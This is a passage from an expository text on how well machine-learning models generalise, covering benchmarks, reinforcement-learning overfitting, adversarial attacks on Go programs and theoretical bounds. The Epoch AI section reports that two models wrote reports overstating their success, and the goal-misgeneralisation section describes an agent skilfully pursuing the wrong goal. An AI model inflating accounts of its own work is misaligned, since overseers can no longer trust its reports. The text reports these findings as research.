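Another approach is to change problems that models already solve. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned questions from a popular set of school arithmetic problems into templates to vary the names and numbers. The models' accuracy varied between versions of the same questions and generally fell when the numbers changed.

A harsher test added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such clauses reduced accuracy by up to 65%. The arithmetic was no harder, so these models were relying partly on school problems seldom including irrelevant numbers. Irrelevant information can also mislead people,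 and the models tested date from 2024.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, examined the steps that language models write out before an answer. They trained small models from scratch to transform strings of letters, for example by moving each letter along the alphabet, and to write out the steps. The models were almost perfect on new strings that needed familiar transformations. Their accuracy dropped to nearly zero when a problem required an unfamiliar combination of transformations, and they did badly when the length or format of the problem changed. The written steps could look reasonable even when the answer was wrong.

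Zhao and colleagues controlled all the training data, so they could be sure what was new to their models, which is impossible with a commercial model. However, their models were trained only on letter puzzles, and CLIP's results suggest that varied training can make a large difference. The experiment shows that fluent reasoning steps do not prove that a model has a general method, but it does not show how often large models lack one.

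### A training method the models had not seen

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, set a much harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a better way to train neural networks and compared the results with a recent human method that two of the models had never seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their success.

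The low scores are good evidence that wide knowledge of published research did not enable these two models to make this particular advance, but they are weaker evidence about generalisation itself. The human method was worth using as a target because it had succeeded, and most ideas that human researchers try fail. A fair comparison would also require knowing how often skilled people, given the same budget and no hint, would come up with something as good.

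Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method. A problem that is new to one model may be familiar to its successor a few months later. In that case, the same test no longer measures how well a model handles a new problem.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models routine office tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This shows that benchmark scores can overstate usefulness, but the cause need not be a change of distribution, since a model might do equally badly on tasks it had trained on. Testing that would require a comparison like the one Koh and colleagues made with wheat fields.

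### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests performance on new tasks with hundreds of small games made by human designers. According to the foundation's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so a player has to work out what to do by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but leading models initially could not. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

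The scores soon rose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% in a set-up that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In December 2026, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* reported 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with this kind of support. The winning entry in that year's competition on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

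With the extra support, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, so it did not succeed by trying every possible move. It wrote down each game's objects and rules in a compact notation of its own and used this to plan. This is strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat solutions from their training data.

It is less clear how far the games lie outside the training distribution. ARC Prize measured the scores on unpublished games, but it has also released public games in the same format, and a developer can train on those or on similar games. The hidden games may then be new draws from a familiar population, just as new websites can be. ARC Prize notes that every game has fixed, predictable mechanics and a definite goal, unlike much of the real world, and it does not regard the result as proof of human-level general intelligence.

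The same model scored 37 percentage points higher when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. This makes earlier failures harder to interpret, because a low score may reflect limits on what the model could remember during the test as well as limits on what it could work out.

### A proof nobody had written

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Claude had no existing proof to copy, so leaked answers cannot explain the success. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the approach but credits Claude with pulling far ahead near the end.

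The proof shows that a model trained on existing mathematics can help produce important new mathematics. It doesn't show how reliably the model can do so, because it is one success on a problem that Alpöge selected and helped to solve, and estimating an error rate would require counting the failures too. A new theorem may also be only partly outside the training distribution, since its individual steps may resemble steps in thousands of earlier proofs even if nobody had combined them this way.

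Nobody needs an error rate to trust this proof, however, because it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step against fixed logical rules. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. Such a check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on what data the writer learned from, so the proof does not need a generalisation guarantee, which is a reason to trust answers that nobody has checked yet.

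A proof checker can make even a very unreliable method useful. Suppose that a model's attempts at a certain kind of theorem are independent and succeed only once in 1,000. A medical test that unreliable would be useless, but 3,000 attempts at a proof have about a 95% chance of including at least one correct one, and the checker will reject the incorrect ones. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended and that the checking program is sound, but neither depends on how well the model generalises.

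Few other tasks have such a check. A doctor cannot run a program that proves whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and a cyclone forecast can be compared with the truth only after the storm. The error rate on new cases therefore still matters for these uses. The Riemann hypothesis example is strong evidence of what models can find, but weak evidence of how often their unchecked answers are right.

### Do people generalise better?

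Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, thinks something fundamental is still missing. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models with excellent test scores could still make elementary mistakes in ordinary work. His example was a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second.

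Part of Sutskever's explanation was that developers design training tasks with the benchmarks in mind. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first, but to a greater degree. If he is right, a high test score is less informative about a model than the same score would be about a person.

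People may learn well partly because evolution has prepared them to see, move and learn. Sutskever accepted this explanation for abilities such as vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. He doubted that it explains how well people learn mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for directly. Evolution could still have helped by improving general abilities that people now use for mathematics.

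The ARC-AGI-3 results challenge Sutskever's complaint more directly. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most of the successful human players needed, so models no longer always need more experience of a new task than people do. But this comparison leaves out Astra's earlier training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and Sutskever's complaint was partly about how much training models need to reach a given level of skill.

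Efficient learning in short games does not seem to extend to every kind of experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test, based on a complex board game, of whether models improve at a hard task by attempting it repeatedly. The results suggested that they struggle to. The test came out before GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, so newer models may do better. For now, Sutskever's claim is too broad to hold for short games with fixed rules, but it remains plausible for work in which people improve over weeks of practice.

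## Overfitting in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy, or rule for choosing actions, through practice. For many years, researchers mostly reported an agent's score in the same environment where it had practised, so a high score could mean that the agent had learned to play a game or had only memorised one way through it.

### Why the usual notions fit badly

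Theorists describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of possible situations, called states, and a set of actions. One rule gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and another gives the reward. The agent's goal is a high total reward. The definition has no test set because the agent is supposed to do well in the same process in which it learns. That is reasonable for a robot that will only ever work on one assembly line.

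It is less reasonable for games that researchers use to measure general skill. A program called Brute searched for sequences of button presses that scored well and repeated them without looking at the screen. Brute once outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari video games (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018, *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The games were so predictable that the same presses worked every time.

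A second difficulty is that the agent's choices affect which data it collects. The cat and dog classifier receives the same photographs whatever it answers, but an agent that always turns left at the first junction of a maze collects no data about the right-hand side. The distribution of states therefore depends on the policy, which changes at every training step. Mistakes can also take an agent into states that its successful runs seldom included. An agent with a 1% chance of making a wrong move at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps.

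Poor exploration can resemble either overfitting or underfitting. An agent that has specialised in one part of a maze may fail in the rest, as an overfitted classifier fails on new photographs. But if the agent never finds a better route, its training score is low too, which looks more like underfitting.

### Levels as cases

Researchers can restore the split between training and test data by treating a whole level as one example. If a program generates a maze from each random number, it defines a distribution over mazes, and a developer can draw some for training and others for testing. The agent still influences which parts of a maze it sees, but not which maze it gets. The generalisation gap is the difference between the agent's average score on the training mazes and its expected score on a new maze from the same distribution.

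The earlier guarantee for held-out tests also applies to reinforcement learning, with independently drawn levels in place of photographs. An agent can see thousands of screens within each level, but these are related, so they do not count as independent cases.

Zhang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the random-label experiments with image networks, made such a split with small mazes. The agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, and the highest possible score was 2.1. In a second version of the task, the researchers reversed the value of each object in the training mazes with probability one half. Each maze kept its own assignment, so an agent could memorise it, but the assignments contained no information about the test mazes. The best agents with convolutional networks had these average scores on the simplest type of maze:

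| Training mazes | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, new mazes | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, all four training scores were perfect, although the agent trained on 10 mazes had learned almost nothing that helped in other mazes. With random rewards, the agents nearly mastered 1,000 mazes that had no pattern to learn. This is sample overfitting in the ordinary sense. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a similar test on tasks with continuous movements. Agents easily memorised random rewards when trained on one random starting configuration, but memorising them was much harder with 100.

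Many researchers had tried to prevent memorisation by adding randomness to a single environment. One method, sticky actions, sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This defeats Brute, because one repeated action can ruin the fixed sequence of actions it relies on. But agents with neural networks respond to what they observe in the maze, so they can recover from a small disturbance. When Zhang and colleagues added sticky actions to the training mazes, badly overfitted agents still scored well on them, but testing the agents on new mazes immediately revealed the overfitting.

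The type of network also affected scores on new mazes. After training on 1,000 mazes, convolutional networks scored 2.0 on new ones, while fully connected networks, the kind that learned the positions of the stars and moons, scored 1.6. A convolutional network's shared filters suit a maze where an object has the same value wherever it is. A larger convolutional network memorised random rewards at least as well as the fully connected one and still did better on new mazes with normal rewards. Its advantage therefore came from its inductive bias, not from a lack of capacity to memorise.

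### How many levels were enough

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to measure the gap more precisely. A character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels, with the same total amount of play, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The better of their two main networks solved these shares:

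| Training levels | Solved in training | Solved among new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The gap between performance on training levels and new ones had nearly closed by 16,000 training levels. The simpler network needed more data, and with 4,000 levels it solved 90% of the training levels and 78% of new ones. In a maze game where agents could see only the cells around them, even the better network had a gap of about 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes, and the gap closed only at about 128,000. The number of levels needed depends on the game, just as the sample size needed in PAC learning depends on the hypothesis class.

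Randomness helped more in CoinRun than in the earlier mazes. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training improved its score on new levels more than standard remedies such as dropout did. This is compatible with the earlier result. Added randomness can reduce overfitting in some games, but an agent that scores well under it may still have overfitted.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games, together called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, adding training levels beyond a certain point also raised the training score, which is unusual in supervised learning. The researchers attribute this to varied sets including easy levels that prepare the agent for harder ones. Larger networks also generalised better.

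In one Procgen experiment, Cobbe and colleagues copied the older way of testing, in which agents always meet the same levels in the same order and must finish each before seeing the next. The agents became competent on the first several levels of most games. When the researchers then chose the levels at random, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing that generalised.

All these agents started with random weights and learned only from their training levels. GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar games without instructions shows that not every AI system needs 10,000 levels to generalise. The experiments are still a good reason to distrust a score from the training environment. They do not test distribution shift, because the new levels came from the same generator as the old ones.

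### The Go program that amateurs' victims could beat

In board games, self-play seems to avoid the problem of a narrow training distribution. An agent can play against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does, and a strong player has presumably had to fix its obvious weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned this way. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search then examines possible continuations. With enough search, it plays far better than any human.

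In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These adversaries could get the copy's network output for any position but could not see its weights. The first adversary caused KataGo to end the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

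The researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule about passing and trained another adversary. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected version when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Against the unprotected version, it still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

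Human amateurs could beat the adversary, even though it beat KataGo, a program that beats professionals. Human experts also learned the ring strategy and used it against several Go programs without a computer's help. So although self-play had made KataGo strong, it had not taught the program to judge a specific kind of position, which an opponent could deliberately bring about.

This resembles source overfitting, with self-play as the training source. In Go, it is unusually clear that the program should handle any position reachable by legal moves. A high average score in self-play reflects how well the program handles each kind of position only in proportion to how often it occurs there, but an adversary can make rare kinds of position occur in nearly every game.

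Finding another policy that keeps KataGo's strength and removes the weakness has proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. KataGo's developer had started some self-play games from examples of the ring attack. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns to improve. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of network. The first two defences stopped the original adversary, but newly trained ones got through:

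| Defended program | New adversary's method | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Induces KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Ring attack from a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Ring attack from the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |

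The transformer also lost to ring attacks, so the convolutional design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an agent whose only opponent evaluates positions the same way has little incentive to explore positions that both misjudge.

In the repeated rounds, the defender usually learned to beat its latest adversary in more than 95% of games. It then lost to a new adversary that changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Humans find these variants about equally easy to handle. The defender had learned to handle new games against a known adversary, but not new forms of the same attack. The attacks also took less computing power than the defence. The adversary that won 81% of games had used less than 5% as much as the defender.

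### The agent that ran past the coin

Another weakness of CoinRun is that the coin is always at the far right, so "go to the coin" and "go to the far right" earn the same reward in every level. An agent could solve 98% of new levels by following either rule, and tests on new levels from the usual generator cannot show which one it learned.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) moved the coin elsewhere after training to test whether the agent had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level. The agent often ran past the coin to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. This is misgeneralisation, in which an agent behaves competently in new cases but follows a different rule from the one people intended.

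The generator always put the coin in the same place, so a million more levels would have supported the wrong rule as strongly as the right one. This differs from overfitting to noise, which more data from the same source would help to average out. The generalisation gap could be zero. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much less common when even a small share of the training levels had the coin in a random place, because the two rules earned different rewards on those levels.

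The classifier that recognises a cat club's logo has the same problem, but an agent's competence changes the consequences. An agent that has merely memorised its levels tends to fail at the first unfamiliar obstacle, whereas the CoinRun agent acts effectively over many steps, but towards the wrong goal. In the game, it only misses a coin. If an agent controls money or machinery, skilled pursuit of the wrong goal could do much more harm than an aimless failure.

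### Language models and checkable rewards

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models on tasks where a program can check the answer. For instance, the model attempts a mathematics problem and receives a reward if its final answer is correct. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked answers.

Chu and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards by arithmetic to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A navigation task changed its instructions from compass directions to left and right. Starting from the same model, the two methods had these results under the new rules:

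| Task, text version | Starting model | After more supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The fine-tuned model's performance collapsed in navigation, but reinforcement learning brought only a modest gain in the card game, where the model still failed 85% of the time. Chu and colleagues also found that some supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning was useful, because it taught the model to answer in a form that the checker could read. If they fine-tuned the model for too long, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under new rules.

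The title's contrast is too general. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin and colleagues (2025) retested the card game and added a box-pushing puzzle. They attributed much of supervised fine-tuning's earlier failure to training with fixed instructions. When they varied the instructions and included worked reasoning, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning. The diversity of the training data, which also mattered for CoinRun's coin, can therefore matter more than the choice of method.

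*Breaking Barriers* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that gains from reinforcement learning transferred unevenly and could vanish in fields that need a different kind of reasoning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) describes mixed evidence, with some studies reporting narrow specialisation and others reporting broader transfer than fine-tuning gives.

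Some apparent gains from reinforcement learning are explained by test questions that leaked into the model's earlier training data. Several groups had reported that Qwen2.5 models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave one of these models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a popular test. The model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions, but for none of the questions in a test published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance.

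The gains on MATH-500 involved test-set overfitting. Training with meaningless rewards could not have taught the model new mathematics, but it could have made the model more likely to produce answers it had already stored. Correct rewards did work on the fresh problems, which is evidence against the conclusion that reinforcement learning never teaches anything.

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that gradient descent will find a solution to the training problems, but that nothing in it favours a solution that works well on new ones. When networks do generalise, he credited researchers who had tried many designs and kept those that transferred. He also considered language models poor evidence about generalisation, because nobody knows exactly what their training data contained.

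The maze results partly support Sutton, because the researchers' choice of a convolutional network improved the agents' scores on new levels. Networks with randomly drawn weights also partly support him, because they generalised about as well as trained ones without gradient descent. But the same few designs generalise across many tasks that nobody had in mind when choosing them. Large networks appear to have a broad bias towards simple patterns, which researchers do not have to rebuild for each problem. Sutton's point about unknown training data is harder to answer, as the MATH-500 results illustrate.

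### Theory for small problems, and for larger ones

Theorists have long had PAC guarantees for reinforcement learning. These typically give an upper bound on how much experience an agent needs before its policy is, with high probability, nearly the best possible. In a small problem, the agent can keep a table with an entry for each state and action pair. But Zhang and colleagues note that the required experience typically grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, which makes the guarantees hard to apply to most real problems.

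In CoinRun, for example, the screen has 64 by 64 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255, so there are about 10^29,592 possible screens. Most never occur in the game, but a bound that covers all of them is useless. The table also treats each screen as a separate problem. A neural network can learn from one screen how to act on a similar one, but the classical bounds don't take this into account.

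The need to explore makes the worst case harder in reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons 50 times and receives a reward only for one exact sequence. There are about 10^15 sequences, and a failed attempt rules out only that sequence. A guarantee for every environment of this length has to cover this one, but most games people play give useful feedback much sooner.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for the property that makes real problems easier. In 155 environments without random events, including Atari and Procgen games, they compared the amount of experience predicted by existing bounds with the amount that popular deep methods needed. The bounds predicted success poorly. A better predictor was whether an agent could choose well by trying each action, playing at random from then on,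 and comparing the average rewards. Deep methods tended to succeed where this worked and fail elsewhere.

The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps an agent must plan ahead before random play gives a good enough estimate of what follows. With ten actions and 100 decisions, there are 10^100 complete action sequences. If the effective horizon is two, the agent needs to compare only 100 two-action sequences at each decision, with enough random play after each to average out luck. The bound on the experience it needs then grows exponentially with the effective horizon rather than with the total number of decisions.

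Later work by Laidlaw and colleagues extended the idea to environments with random events. Their method gathers experience through random play and uses ordinary supervised learning to estimate the value of actions, so its guarantee assumes that the supervised part generalises to new cases from the same distribution. This partly explains why deep methods can learn a game with a manageable amount of experience, but not why the resulting policy would work in a different game.

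### Certificates for policies

PAC-Bayes bounds, which charge a model for its distance from a preference fixed before the data, can give a certificate for a trained policy. The difficulty is that successive steps of a run depend on each other. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, handle this with the mixing time, τ, which measures how many steps the environment takes to forget where it started. Slower forgetting means that a long run contains less independent information. With probability at least 1 − δ, their bound is

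expected return ≥ measured return − √[R²(1 − γ^(2H)) τ (KL + ln(√2/δ)) / (T(1 − γ²))].

Here T is the number of runs and H is the number of steps in each. R is the largest possible reward per step, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. KL measures how far the chosen distribution over policies is from the prior distribution.

Suppose that R = 1, γ = 0.99 and KL = 10, with 100 runs of 500 steps and δ = 0.1. The highest possible return is about 99. The certificate is about 2.5 below the measured return if τ is 1, and about 25 below if τ is 100. Earlier bounds of this kind needed data in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million for this discount. The new bound needs data in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100.

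Zitouni and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots that learn to run, hop or walk. Agents trained with it performed about as well as those trained with the standard method it builds on. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the certificate became informative within 100,000 steps and tightened as training continued.

The certificate is less secure than the formula suggests, because the true mixing time is unknown. The researchers estimate it from how long rewards remain correlated, and an estimate that is too low makes the certificate stronger than the data justify. They therefore use high estimates, and found that even large overestimates left the certificate useful. The certificate also covers only new runs in the same simulator, so it would not cover a robot with a worn joint or one on a slippery floor.

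### Certificates for checkable-reward training

In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues published the first informative bounds for language models with billions of weights that had learned from checkable rewards. Prompts replace photographs as the independent cases. The model's answers are random, because it picks each token by chance, and the probabilities depend on its weights. The researchers deal with this by drawing all the random numbers in advance. Given a prompt and these numbers, each setting of the weights produces one definite answer, so an ordinary compression bound applies:

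expected reward ≥ measured reward − Δ(1 + 1/√n) √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)].

Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest reward, m is the number of training prompts, n is the number of answers sampled for each prompt, and C is the size in bits of the compressed change to the model. Sampling more answers to the same prompts reduces only the small term 1/√n, so a much tighter bound requires more prompts or a smaller compressed change.

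The bound depends on the final file, not on how it was found. Zhu and colleagues therefore first trained a large set of adjustments to Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-weight model, then trained a much more compact version of those adjustments to imitate the result. The compact version has 3,984 adjustable numbers, each with five possible values, and takes up about 3,400 to 8,000 bits. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the compact versions kept 84% to 97% of the larger version's accuracy.

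For mathematics, the file has 7,726 bits and there are 456,285 prompts. With 64 answers per prompt and 95% confidence, the penalty is about 9 percentage points. Measuring accuracy on a subsample of 4,096 prompts adds about 2 more. Across the four fields, the certified accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the compact model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the model's accuracy before training. The certificates therefore establish that the model improved on its training distribution.

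Zhu and colleagues also give a bound for database queries on the reward scale used in training, which runs from −1 for a malformed answer to 1 for a correct one. They report a certified average reward of 0.56, compared with a measured 0.64 after training and 0.04 before. Their formula for a subsample gives a margin of about 0.12 on this wider scale, which would lower the certified average to about 0.52, still far above the original model's score.

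As with the certificates for language-model judges, the result would be invalid if the starting model had already trained on the sample. The mathematics problems come from a public collection, and Wu and colleagues' results for an older Qwen model make such prior training a real possibility. The certificates also cover only a four-billion-weight model, and Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has shown the same compression works for much larger ones.

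For a guarantee on a new distribution of prompts, Zhu and colleagues need a sample from that distribution, a checker that can score answers to it, and a model chosen without using the sample. The penalty for the size of the file then disappears, and with 4,096 new prompts and 64 answers to each, the margin is about 2.4 points. This is a held-out test on the new distribution, with an allowance for randomness in the answers, and does not predict performance there from the old prompts.

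Zhu and colleagues computed a certificate for each of the 12 ways of training in one of four fields and testing in another. Nine of the certificates exceeded the original model's accuracy in the new field. The largest improvement, 25.9 points, came from training on mathematics and testing on general knowledge. Training on database queries did not produce a certified gain in mathematics. The certificates do not cover an environment that keeps changing after the test, such as a live online tool, which Zhu and colleagues leave to future work.

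## Guarantees that drop the same-distribution assumption

Zhu and colleagues needed scored answers from a new distribution of prompts to certify a language model on it. Other theorems cover a new distribution without such a sample in advance. No method can do well on every possible new distribution, so each theorem replaces the same-distribution assumption with a different one. Some assume limits on how the distribution may change, and others assume the learner gets extra help, such as a correction after every answer or permission not to answer.

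### The distance between two sources

The best-known result comes from domain adaptation, the study of how to learn from one source and do well on another. Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues published it in 2006 and refined it in 2010. Let D be the training distribution and D′ the new one. In terms of true errors, every rule h in a class H satisfies

error of h on D′ ≤ error of h on D + d + λ.

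- A held-out test can estimate the error on D.
- The distance d compares the two sources through the rules in H. Any two rules disagree on some share of the cases from D and some share of those from D′. The largest difference between these shares, over all pairs of rules, is d.
- The term λ is the lowest total of the two errors, on D and on D′, that any single rule in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let g be the rule that achieves λ. If h gets a case from D′ wrong, then either g is wrong too or the two rules disagree. So the error of h on D′ is at most the error of g on D′ plus the rate at which h and g disagree there. This disagreement rate is at most d higher on D′ than on D. On D, the rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

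Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and each rule is a cut-off. Two cut-offs disagree only on the numbers between them, so d is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any interval. If D is uniform and 60% of D′ lies in the upper half, spread evenly within each half, then d is 10 percentage points. If h errs on 3% of inputs from D, and the best cut-off for both sources errs on 1% of inputs from each, the error of h on D′ is at most 3 + 10 + (1 + 1) = 15%.

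A team can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) reports that all known algorithms for such distances take exponential time, even for linear rules and decision trees. The team cannot estimate λ without labels from D′, so it usually has to assume that λ is small. If people swap the words "cat" and "dog", every rule's two errors add up to 100%, and the bound gives no information about the error on D′.

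A more common problem is that d includes differences that don't matter. The rule that flips when the corner pixel turns yellow agrees with the intended rule on every training photograph. If all the new photographs have a yellow corner, d is 100% and the bound is vacuous, as Aaronson and colleagues point out. Rosenfeld and Garg's *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* adds that such bounds are usually vacuous on real data too.

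### Enough overlap

A second approach limits how much more common any kind of error can become. Aaronson and colleagues consider every event with probability at least ε under D′, and divide its probability under D by its probability under D′. The smallest of these ratios is ρ. If ρ is 0.01, every event with probability at least ε in use was at most 100 times rarer in training.

If a rule errs on D′ with probability ε or more, its errors are one of these events, so it errs on D with probability at least ρε. A learner that rules out such errors on D has therefore ruled out the bad rules for D′. The old proof works with ρε in place of ε, as long as the labels keep their meaning and some rule in the class is perfect. For the class of about a million rules, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the finite-class formula becomes

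m ≥ (13.86 + 4.61) / (0.01 × 0.05),

or about 37,000 examples where 370 would do without a shift.

For the classifier that failed with a night-vision camera, ρ is 0.03, because night photographs made up 3% of its training source. About 12,300 examples are enough to guarantee an error of at most 5% on the new camera.

When no rule in the class is perfect, the number of examples needed grows much faster, in proportion to 1/ρ². The 15,300 examples of the agnostic case become about 153 million when ρ is 0.01. The guarantee is also weaker, because Aaronson and colleagues bound the error on D′ by (opt + λ)/ρ + ε, where opt is the lowest error of any rule in the class on D. Since λ can't be smaller than opt, the bound for this ρ exceeds 100% even if the best rule is wrong on only one in 200 cases from D.

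Aaronson and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't cover most of the cases people care about, because ρ can be zero when some new inputs never occurred in training.

### Rules that use few features

Their main theorem allows for such inputs by dividing each case into features, such as the pixels of a picture or the answers on a census form. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n features. Suppose that the true rule f is k-sparse and that the learner considers only k-sparse rules. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the sufficient sample size is proportional to

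(v + k log n) / ε,

where v is the VC dimension of the rules that use a given set of k features. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that fits the sample then has an error of at most ε on D. It also has an error of at most ε on every D′ in which the features that h or f uses have the same joint distribution as in D. The other features can change in any way at all.

This works because only the features that h or f uses can affect whether they agree. If the joint distribution of these features is the same under D and D′, h and f disagree equally often on both, and the ordinary PAC bound limits how often they disagree on D.

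A learner can search many features for the right ones without needing many more examples. Suppose every feature is a yes-or-no answer and the true rule uses three of 1,000 features. There are about 166 million ways to choose three features and 256 possible rules for each choice. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the finite-class formula gives about 580 examples. With a million features, it gives about 1,000 examples.

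The condition must cover the features used by the learned rule as well as those used by the true one. Otherwise the learned rule could also use the corner pixel and fail when that pixel changed. The joint distribution of the features must also stay the same, not just the distribution of each feature. Suppose that on each of two websites, half the pictures show cats and half carry a cat club's logo. On the first site the logo appears on exactly the cat pictures, and on the second it appears at random. Each feature is equally common on both sites, but a rule that labels a picture "cat" whenever it has the logo makes no errors on the first site and is wrong about half the pictures on the second.

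A team can usually see which features its learned rule uses, at least if the rule is simple. But the team may not know which features the true rule uses, so it cannot fully check the condition before relying on the guarantee.

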